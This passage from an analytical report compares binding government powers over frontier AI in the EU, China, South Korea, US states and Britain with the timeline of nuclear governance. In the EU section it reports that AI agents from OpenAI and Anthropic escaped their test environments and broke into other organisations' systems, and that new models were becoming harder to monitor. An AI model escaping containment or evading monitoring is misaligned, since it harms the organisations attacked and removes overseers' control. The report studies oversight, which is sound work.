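The government came closest to answering on 30 November, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other parliamentary committees. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that he read out a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it was highly uncertain about this. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI. He sought international agreement on four guardrails,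 one of which was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* described him as asking companies to be transparent and "offering" them AISI's help with evaluation, which they can turn down.

AISI evidently had the Prime Minister's attention. Such influence may be worth more than a power no minister is willing to use, but it can disappear when the minister changes.

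### Testing the case for voluntary access

One argument for the voluntary system is that it could start quickly. The British government could open its AI Safety Institute in 2023 without waiting for Parliament to define a frontier model, and the institute could begin hiring and learning how to test. Speed was a good reason to start with a voluntary body, but it is a weaker one for keeping it three years later, since ministers could have prepared a bill while the institute was at work.

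Narayan's claim that capability wins access is plausible. Developers gain little from a test by people who do not understand their product, and AISI can offer them expertise and knowledge of security threats that they may lack. But the American record suggests that other factors matter too. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* put the US centre's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, yet the centre has agreements with five leading developers. Its budget understates its ability because it can draw on experts from elsewhere in government. But all five companies are American or have American parents, and they have obvious reasons to stay on good terms with the US government, whatever the quality of the centre's testers.

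A body that cannot punish developers may also be shown more. A company that fears a fine will have its lawyers decide what to hand over, and they may choose the least that the law allows. CAISI and AISI receive unfiltered models, which fits this theory but does not prove it. By Narayan's own account, no country outside the United States has used a statute to obtain models before release, so nobody can yet compare what developers show voluntarily with what they would show under a legal requirement.

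Even if the theory is right, it matters which developers refuse. Suppose a voluntary tester sees only models from companies that cooperate, and spots 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. A tester with legal powers sees every model but spots only 60 per cent of the dangerous ones, because companies are guarded with it. The voluntary tester does better if the cooperative companies build 90 per cent of all dangerous models, since it then catches 81 per cent of the total, but worse if they build only half, since it then catches 45 per cent. The two testers catch the same number when the cooperative companies build two-thirds.

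These numbers are invented, but a company that knows its model is dangerous has more reason than most to keep testers out. Narayan's list of companies whose recent models AISI had evaluated did not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. AISI can test a Chinese model once its developer has published the weights, but that is too late to affect the release.

Voluntary access also lets the developer set the timetable. Maynard complained about the compressed testing window, and Narayan's defence of AISI's skill does not answer that complaint, because good evaluators still need time. A law could set a minimum testing period and require access to the final version as well as the stripped-down one. eWeek pointed out that any requirement would have to specify whether it covered only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access. AISI's July tests suggest that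 it should cover the agent, because the agents did things that a model without internet access could not have done.

Narayan's other defence was that Britain has limited room to act, since none of the leading developers is based or trains its models there. Britain can't stop those developers from building a model, but it can control what they sell to its residents. Italy's Garante restricted ChatGPT in Italy when OpenAI had no office in the EU. Britain could do the same, at the risk that a developer would leave the British market and stop cooperating with AISI. Narayan was also right that no British order could recall a Chinese model once its weights were public. That is a good reason to invest in defences, as he proposed, but not to forgo power over commercial services, which a company can switch off.

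By proposing a separate regulator, the committee tried to keep the benefits of both arrangements. AISI would remain a technical body that developers could trust, while the regulator gave the orders. But AISI would have to decide whether to tell the regulator when it found something alarming. If it did, developers would have as much reason to be guarded with AISI as with the regulator. If it kept the finding confidential, the regulator would need its own testers and its own right to see the model.

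## Binding powers over AI held by other authorities

The British committee wanted a regulator that could demand a model, delay its release and suspend it afterwards. The European Commission has held roughly these powers since August 2026. China has required companies to clear public AI services with a regulator since 2023, and in June 2026 a single directive from the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to two models for all customers. Scoring only the AI safety institutes omits these powers and leads to the wrong conclusion that nobody can compel an AI company to do anything.

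### Four powers under the EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Part of it covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform many tasks. Developers of these models have had legal duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, does most of the enforcement work.

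The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the main powers in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*:

1. Information (Article 91). The Commission can request the documents that the Act makes a provider keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying.
2. Evaluation (Article 92). The AI Office can test a model if the documents are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. It has to consult a board of member states first. It can appoint outside experts, and the Commission can request access to the model and its source code.
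3. Corrective measures (Article 93). The Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Fines (Article 101). A provider that breaks the rules, intentionally or through negligence, faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a request for information, access or corrective measures.

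A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

A provider can be fined for refusing a request, so these powers are stronger than the word "request" suggests. The Commission also doesn't have to try milder measures first. It needs an evaluation before it can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but Article 93 does not require one for a request to withdraw a model.

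The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of access. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators can ask for the model's weights, the machines that host it, and every level of access the provider gives its own employees. They may also inspect and change the system's state while using it. The provider must not impose technical limits that would spoil the test, and the Commission can make the provider switch off logging so that it cannot watch what the evaluators try. CAISI and AISI have received models with reduced safeguards, but only because the developers agreed.

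The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. The measures can include keeping a model off the market.

This emergency power may be open to challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that required it to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. Neither mentions interim orders. A company kept off the market could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the EU's legislators never granted.

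It is also uncertain how early the Commission can step in, and no court has settled the matter. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A developer could therefore argue that Article 92 does not cover unreleased models. The Commission could reply that a power to keep models off the market would be pointless if it could never act before release.

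| Question | European Commission, 1 December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The AI Act, an EU regulation that binds companies directly | 2 |
| Whom it binds | Providers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based | 2 |
| Compelled access | Documents and the model itself, including its weights | 2 |
| Power to stop | Requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, enforced by fines; interim orders | 2 |
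| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 2 |
| Ease of withdrawal | The EU would have to amend the Act | 2 |

On paper, this matches the AEC's profile. The top score for stopping a model is the least certain of the six because it relies on a fine to enforce Article 93 and on an untested emergency power.

The founding date is February 2024, when the AI Office opened. The powers date from June 2024 and took effect on 2 August 2026. In the meantime, EU legislators amended other parts of the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* described their plan to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but noted that the delay would not directly affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93. The fourth date, first use, is harder to establish.

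### The first information requests

Published accounts give three dates for the Commission's first requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August 2026. He is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he was well placed to know. Mondaq gives 29 August, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives 1 September.

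The 24th is almost certainly right. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* appeared on Wednesday 26 August and reported that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. This rules out both later dates. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, posted about the requests on LinkedIn the following weekend, and a spokesman gave the press more detail on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). The later dates probably come from these announcements.

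In its requests, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

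Companies had to answer the August requests, even though, according to Mätzler, the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. In EU competition law, a company can ignore a simple request and must answer only if the Commission follows up with a formal decision. Mondaq describes a similar rule in the AI Act, but that rule concerns certain AI systems, meaning finished products, that the AI Office supervises under Article 75, rather than general-purpose models.

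Euractiv reported that a company would risk a fine only after ignoring a second request. The Commission may well intend to proceed this way, but the two articles contain no such rule.

After OpenAI and Anthropic replied to its earlier questions, the AI Office sent them more on Friday 6 November, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon the following week (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). Over the summer, AI agents from both companies had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Commission asked how many such incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models were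 becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If she is right, the power to compel information will not help much, because companies can provide only what they know. The Commission would have to run its own evaluation to learn more.

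By early December there was no public sign that it had done so, requested a corrective measure or imposed a fine. In November Virkkunen said that the AI Office was still analysing the first replies and that formal investigations were possible. The profile should therefore read "information: used 24 August 2026" and "evaluation, corrective measures and fines: in effect, not known to have been used". Four months is not long for a regulator, and a provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before any fine. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

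Staffing could hold the Commission back for longer. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluations unit had 36 people, about one for each company that received a request in August. The British institute, which cannot demand anything, has more than 100 technical staff. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain is hardly neutral, since it was also behind an open letter in November that urged EU leaders to use every power in the Act, up to fines and removal from the market. But as the letter points out, the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, so the Commission needs people who can check those declarations, whatever the exact number.

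The Commission can hire outside experts to fill some of the gap, but it has to consider their financial and contractual ties to the provider over at least the previous 12 months. This may rule out some of the people who know frontier models best.

### China's filing system

China had binding rules for chatbots before the Bletchley summit. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August.

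Article 17 requires a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. In practice this covers most chatbots open to the public. The Chinese word for the procedure means "filing", but the procedure works more like a licence, since a company normally waits for clearance before it launches. The first group of companies, including Baidu, opened their chatbots to the public on 31 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration reported that 302 services had completed the procedure by the end of 2024.

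The assessment mostly tests what a model says. A technical standard of early 2024, known as TC260-003, lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state;
- discrimination;
- commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property;
- violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy;
- answers too unreliable for sensitive uses, such as medical advice.

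The company assembles at least 2,000 test questions and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions that it ought to refuse. The standard also includes harmless questions, of which the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent, so that companies can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

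These pass marks make sense for a censor who wants to keep forbidden content rare. They would be far too low for catastrophic risks, because a model that gave working instructions for a nerve agent one time in twenty would still be dangerous. The standard directs companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these.

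The Chinese system also qualifies Narayan's claim that he knew of no country outside the United States using a statute to get models before release. His claim may be literally true, because China's measures are agency rules rather than statutes, but the Chinese regulator does review services before the public can use them. It mainly reviews Chinese models, and for purposes a British regulator would not share.

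### South Korea's AI Basic Act and Australia's proposal

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It makes companies label AI-generated content, imposes extra duties for AI used in areas such as health care and lending, and requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks. A decree sets the threshold for these models at 10²⁶ computing operations in training.

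The Ministry of Science and ICT can demand documents and send officials into a company's offices when it suspects a violation. It can then order the company to stop or correct what it is doing. These powers are strong, but the maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer could easily afford to pay the maximum every day, though it might care more about its reputation or its other dealings with the ministry.

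| Question | Cyberspace Administration of China | South Korean ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Agency rules: 1 | Statute: 2 |
| Whom it binds | Services offered to the public in mainland China: 1 | Companies whose AI falls into the Act's categories: 1 |
| Compelled access | Details of training data and algorithms, and technical help: at least 1 | Documents and entry to premises: 2 |
| Power to stop | It can withhold clearance or order a suspension: 2 | Its own order to stop or correct a violation: 2 |
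| Penalties | Warnings, and fines under other laws on data and cybersecurity: 1 | Up to 30 million won: 1 |
| Ease of withdrawal | The agencies can change their own rules: 1 | Only new legislation can remove it: 2 |
| Power enacted | July 2023 | December 2024 |
| Power in effect | 15 August 2023 | 22 January 2026 |
| Power first used | 31 August 2023, when the first services opened | Fines not expected before 2027 |

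China's Cyberspace Administration and Italy's Garante are both older than their AI powers, so a count of new AI bodies would leave them out. The Cyberspace Administration goes back to an office that the Chinese government set up in 2011. The Korean Act also gives that country's AI safety institute a basis in statute, but the ministry holds the power to give orders.

Australia's proposal of 10 November 2026 for an AI regulator is not yet law, so it gets no marks.

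### Reporting laws in California and New York

American states have focused on requiring developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must also send the office summaries of the risks from using its models internally, which matters because a dangerous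 model can do harm before its developer sells it.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. This gives legal force to the kind of promise that companies made at Seoul. But because developers write their own frameworks, they face less legal risk from a vague one than from a precise one.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold but a shorter deadline: developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report on them each year. The version the legislature originally passed would have banned releasing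 a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Illinois legislators also took up frontier AI in SB 315.

| Question | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | State statute: 2 | State statute: 2 |
| Whom it binds | Developers above a computing threshold: 1 | Large developers: 1 |
| Compelled access | Reports and published frameworks: 1 | Reports and published frameworks: 1 |
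| Power to stop | None: 0 | None: 0 |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation: 1 | Up to $3 million per violation: 1 |
| Ease of withdrawal | New legislation, state or federal: 2 | New legislation, state or federal: 2 |
| Power enacted | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Power in effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

New York's law was not yet in force in December 2026, so the entry in its column is "enacted, not in effect". New York's new office would add one to a count of bodies founded. California would not add to that count because it gave the work to an existing emergency agency.

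Fixed fines matter less to companies as they grow. California's maximum is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million and 0.005 per cent for one with $20 billion, compared with 3 per cent in the EU. Neither state can demand to see a model, so officials there would depend on the developer's own account of what went wrong. Congress could also override both laws by statute. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but an order cannot repeal them. It can only direct officials to challenge the laws in court or put pressure on the states.

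### The revoked federal reporting duty

The US government also briefly required AI companies to report to it. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

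The duty applied from late January 2024, and the White House announced that month that it was using the Act to compel reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending binding federal authority to make frontier developers report on their models after about a year.

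Since then, members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. In September 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for evaluation before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day. Mills reported that Senators Schatz and Warner introduced another on 24 September 2026. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million for a violation that lasted a year.

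Any bill Congress has not passed will lapse when the current term ends on 3 January 2027. The next Congress may be more receptive. Uuk, summarising the *Financial Times*, noted that the Democrats had won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. A president who opposes regulation could still veto its bills.

### The export-control directive of June 2026

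On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive covering Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then suspended access for all customers, including Americans.

The department's export powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress wrote mainly with goods and technical know-how in mind. The department can require a licence before a controlled item leaves the country or before a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. A company that serves millions of people online may have no quick way to tell which of them are foreign nationals, which would explain why an export measure led to a shutdown for everybody.

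Export officials had tried a more predictable approach before. In January 2025, under President Biden, the department published a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private. The rule set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and gave companies until May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Thirteen months later, the department used export controls again, this time on one company's models.

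| Question | Reporting duty, 2024 | Export controls, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order under a 1950 statute: 1 | Directive under a 2018 statute: 1 |
| Whom it binds | Developers above a computing threshold: 1 | One developer: 1 |
| Compelled access | Information and test results: 1 | Records, for enforcing export law: 1 |
| Power to stop | None: 0 | It can forbid exports without a licence: 2 |
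| Penalties | Up to a year in prison: 2 | Up to 20 years in prison: 2 |
| Ease of withdrawal | The president can revoke it alone: 1 | The department can lift it alone: 1 |
| Power enacted | October 2023 | August 2018 |
| Power in effect | January 2024 to January 2025 | August 2018 |
| Power used | January 2024 | 12 June 2026 |

In both cases the department existed long before it gained the powers, so neither case adds to the count of bodies founded. CAISI is part of the same department. Someone who profiled only CAISI in June 2026 would have found no binding powers, even though the department's export officials could cut off customers' access to a frontier model.

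### Published and improvised powers

The June directive is the clearest case so far of an American authority stopping a frontier model, and it used no law written for AI. It shows that the US government has more power over developers than the safety institutes' profiles suggest. But a power that officials improvise from a general statute differs from one that legislators publish in advance, even when both score a 2 for stopping a model.

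When a power is published, companies can find out beforehand whom it covers, what they must do and how they can appeal. Under the AI Act, the Commission has to give reasons when it demands access to a model. Before imposing a fine, it has to send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. These steps are slow, but they make it harder to punish a company for its politics or to favour a competitor. They also leave a record that other developers can learn from.

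The 2018 export Act offers much less protection. Congress exempted the department's export decisions from most of the ordinary law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but it would have trouble persuading a judge to consider whether the decision was reasonable. Officials can also drop a restriction as quickly as they imposed it. In April 2025 the department told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chips to China, and in July Nvidia said the government had assured it that the licences would be granted.

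Speed is the best argument for improvised powers. If a developer released a model that helped people attack hospitals, a regulator could not reasonably wait for an evaluation, preliminary findings and 21 days of written observations. But legislators can provide for emergencies without giving up review. Italy's urgent order against ChatGPT took effect at once but would have lapsed without the full board's approval. The Commission's interim measures are meant to do the same, though they might not survive a challenge.

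The authorities also differ in what they can stop:

| Authority | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The supply of a general-purpose model in the EU | Supply and use elsewhere |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | A public AI service in mainland China | Research and internal use |
| South Korean ministry | Conduct that breaks the AI Basic Act | Dangerous conduct that the Act allows |
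| California and New York | Nothing directly; they can seek fines afterwards | The release of a model |
| US Commerce Department, through export controls | Transfers abroad or to foreign nationals | Use by Americans at home, at least on paper |

None of these laws gives an authority an express power to stop a developer from training a model. They apply mainly to supply, public services or reporting, so a company could build a very dangerous system and run it on its own computers before most of them had any effect. California would receive a summary of the risks but could not order the company to stop. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also controlled production, making it a crime to produce fissionable material without authorisation even if the producer never sold or moved any.

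## Placing both records on one calendar

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act 360 days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The UK government launched its AI institute 337 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the European Commission could not enforce the AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models until 1,341 days after the release. AI governance looks slightly faster than nuclear governance by the first AI figure and far slower by the second, so anyone comparing the two records has to state which events they are pairing and why.

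### The intervals in days

The nuclear clock starts on 6 August 1945, the day of the Hiroshima bombing, and the AI clock on 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released. Both starting dates are stipulated, and each counts as day 0. UNAEC was founded on 24 January 1946, which is day 171 of the nuclear clock, counting 25 days left in August, 122 from September through December, and 24 in January.

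| Event | Date | Days from start | Level | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNAEC | 24 Jan 1946 | 171 | International | Founded, without powers |
| Atomic Energy Act | 1 Aug 1946 | 360 | National | AEC founded, powers enacted and in effect |
| AEC takeover | 1 Jan 1947 | 513 | National | First use of powers |
| IAEA statute | 29 July 1957 | 4,375 | International | Founded, statute in force |
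| Chinese measures | 15 Aug 2023 | 258 | National | Powers in effect |
| UK AI Safety Institute | 2 Nov 2023 | 337 | National | Founded, without powers |
| California's SB 53 | 1 Jan 2026 | 1,128 | State | Powers in effect |
| EU enforcement powers | 2 Aug 2026 | 1,341 | EU | Powers in effect |

1 December 2026 was day 1,462 on the AI clock. Day 1,462 on the nuclear clock was 7 August 1949, about three weeks before the first Soviet atomic test. By then the AEC had held its powers for three years, and the IAEA was still almost eight years away.

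### Comparing like with like

The rule is to compare national bodies with national bodies and international bodies with international bodies, and to use the same one of the four dates for both. The date a body was founded should not be compared with the date a power took effect.

The optimist's favourite pairing, the British institute with the IAEA, breaks the first half of this rule. It puts AI 4,038 days ahead, or about eleven years. The lead over the AEC, the other national body, is only 23 days, which is too small to support much. Research Professional News dates the institute only to November 2023, which could mean any day from 336 to 365, so a researcher relying on that date alone couldn't tell which body came first on the shared calendar.

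The nuclear side founded an international body much sooner. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in November 2024, on day 702 at the earliest, which is at least 531 days later in the count than UNAEC. According to the Associated Press, Andy Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027, which would be around day 1,800.

International powers are harder to compare because there are so few on the AI side to record. The closest is a treaty on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported that by September 2026 only the EU had deposited one. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan had signed,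 which obliges them not to defeat the treaty's purpose but does not yet bind them to its terms.

AI governance could still easily prove faster in this comparison. Day 4,375 on the AI clock is 22 November 2034, so a treaty that enters into force before then would arrive sooner than the IAEA did. But the Council of Europe's treaty would be a poor equivalent to the IAEA, whose statute provided for inspectors. Under the treaty, a conference of the parties would interpret the text and monitor how governments carried it out, with no power to impose sanctions.

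The EU fits neither category well. It is not a country, but its law binds companies directly, which the IAEA's never did. Its best nuclear counterpart is Euratom, whose treaty took effect on 1 January 1958, day 4,531. Compared with Euratom, AI governance is 3,190 days ahead. The gap probably owes more to European integration than to greater alarm about AI, because the EU already had a parliament and a regulator's staff in 2022, while Euratom's six founders had to negotiate a community from scratch.

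### The first power anywhere and the first in the United States

If we compare when any country first had a binding power written for each technology, AI leads by 102 days. China's measures took effect on day 258 and the American Act on day 360.

Now suppose the count ends when a binding power takes effect nationally in the United States, where most frontier developers are based. By 1 December 2026, Congress had passed no law giving a federal body such power over frontier models. The nuclear count is still 360 days, while the AI count is at least 1,462 days, about four times as long.

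Several bills would create binding powers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had hoped to combine it with other AI bills for a possible floor vote in December. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relayed news in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that his Democratic co-author was rewriting it and might go ahead without him. A separate bill of 10 November would make developers submit models to the National Security Agency before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

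None of these bills can change the verdict. Even a law in force on 31 December 2026 would have taken 1,492 days.

The right question depends on how the answer will be used. China's date is good evidence that a government can impose binding rules on chatbots within nine months, which rebuts the excuse that nobody could have moved so fast. But it doesn't help someone worried about a model that a company in San Francisco is training, because the Chinese regulator has no authority there.

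The "anywhere" figure is also fragile, because it is the earliest date in any country and one overlooked law can change it. New Zealand's Atomic Energy Act 1945 put the country's natural uranium under state ownership by the end of that year (day 147). Counting that law puts the nuclear side ahead of China's measures. But China also had rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated text, images and sound, which took effect on 10 January 2023 (day 41). Counting those puts AI ahead again, although China issued them shortly before ChatGPT's release, so they were not a response to it.

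Counting general laws would make the comparison meaningless, because by that measure both technologies were under binding authority before day 0. Italy's order against ChatGPT came on day 120, but the privacy law behind it had applied since 2018, and American wartime controls on uranium predated Hiroshima. General laws are best left out on both sides, along with the American export-control directive of June 2026, which relied on a 2018 statute.

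### From founding a body to giving it power

A second measure, the lag between founding a body and the day its first binding power takes effect, does not depend on when each clock starts. The European Commission founded the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, day 420, and enforcement began on day 1,341, so the lag is 921 days. Starting the AI clock 100 days earlier would add 100 to both day numbers and leave the lag unchanged.

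| Body | Founded | First binding power in effect | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC | 1 Aug 1946 | 1 Aug 1946 | 0 |
| IAEA | 29 July 1957 | March 1959 | About 600 |
| EU AI Office | 24 Jan 2024 | 2 Aug 2026 | 921 |
| UK institute | 2 Nov 2023 | None by 1 Dec 2026 | 1,125 and running |

The AEC had no lag because the US Congress created it and its powers in one text. That text made the AEC an owner "by virtue of this Act", without any further step.

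The IAEA's entry is a judgement call. Its inspectors had rights on paper from the first day, but no state had to admit them until Japan accepted safeguards in March 1959. Japan had volunteered, but once its agreement was in force it could not lawfully turn inspectors away. The same can't be said of a developer's agreement with the British institute. A stricter coder might use the first comprehensive agreement, Finland's in February 1972, which would make the lag about 5,300 days, the longest of the four instead of the second shortest.

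Most of the AI Office's 921-day lag was deliberate. The Commission opened the office 141 days before the AI Act was adopted on 13 June 2024. The other 780 days were a waiting period that legislators wrote into the Act so that companies and officials could prepare.

The measure penalises early founding. If the Commission had waited until 2 August 2026 to open its AI Office, the lag would have been zero, but developers would have been no more tightly bound and the office would have started work without staff. The measure also doesn't apply to China, where an existing regulator took on the new powers. It is useful for finding bodies that have gone a long time without authority, but a short lag does not prove that a government acted quickly.

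The British lag may never end. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". If ministers accept the November committee's plan for a separate regulator, developers in Britain will face binding authority while the government's AI institute still has none, so a country's progress can't be judged by one body's lag.

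The American institute, now called CAISSI, is in the same position. It also lacks formal authorisation from Congress, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted. The draft bill FedScoop described would replace the centre's administrative mandate with a statutory one and provide $100 million a year, but the centre's standards would still be voluntary. The FRONTIER Act and the November bill would not give it binding powers either, because they assign those powers to the Commerce Secretary and the National Security Agency.

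### Which choices reverse the result

The sensitivity check changes one coding choice at a time and keeps the others fixed. Figures for clocks still running are as of 1 December 2026.

| Comparison | Result before the change | Single change | Result after | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First national body | AI ahead by 23 | Date the British body from its taskforce of April 2023 | AI ahead by at least 209 | No |
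| First national body | AI ahead by 23 | Use UNAEC in place of the AEC | Nuclear ahead by 166 | Yes |
| First power anywhere | AI ahead by 102 | Date the AEC's power from its takeover | AI ahead by 255 | No |
| First power anywhere | AI ahead by 102 | Count only laws passed by a legislature | Nuclear ahead by at least 201 | Yes |
| First power anywhere | AI ahead by 102 | Add New Zealand's 1945 Act | Nuclear ahead by at least 111 | Yes |
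| First US national power | Nuclear ahead by at least 1,102 | Date the AEC's power from its takeover | Nuclear ahead by at least 949 | No |
| First US national power | Nuclear ahead by at least 1,102 | Accept California's SB 53 as a substitute | Nuclear ahead by 768 | No |
| First US national power | Nuclear ahead by at least 1,102 | Count President Biden's revoked reporting duty | Nuclear ahead by 64 | No |
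| EU powers | AI ahead of Euratom by 3,190 | Treat the EU as a country and use the AEC | Nuclear ahead by 981 | Yes |
| Founding-to-power lag | AEC shorter than the AI Office by 921 | Date the AEC's power from its first known regulations | AEC shorter by 679 | No |

The choice about legislatures matters because China's measures are agency rules. The earliest law from a legislature in the AI record is the EU's AI Act. Its adoption took until day 561, longer than the Atomic Energy Act took, and it became enforceable only after that.

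Only the American result and the lag hold under every change in the table, and a single entry nearly reverses the American result. Biden's order made developers report on their largest training runs from 28 January 2024, day 424, and including it cuts the nuclear lead from more than 1,100 days to 64. AI is ahead by 89 days if we also date the AEC's power from its takeover on day 513, and by 26 days if we compare signatures instead of effective dates.

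Those pairings are hard to defend. The reporting duty lasted 358 days and never let an official stop anything. The AEC's powers were still in force at the same point on the nuclear clock. A researcher who includes the duty should give its end date beside its start date, so readers can see that by day 782 the United States again had no such power.

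## Checking the yardsticks against access and control in practice

Day counts and marks are useful only if they help predict what happens to the technology. If the founding count is a good guide, new bodies and pledges should get outside testers into the laboratories or lead to laws. If binding authority is the better guide, bodies with high marks should see more and prevent more than bodies with none. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a few AI models, two laws and one reactor, but it counts against both yardsticks.

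### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

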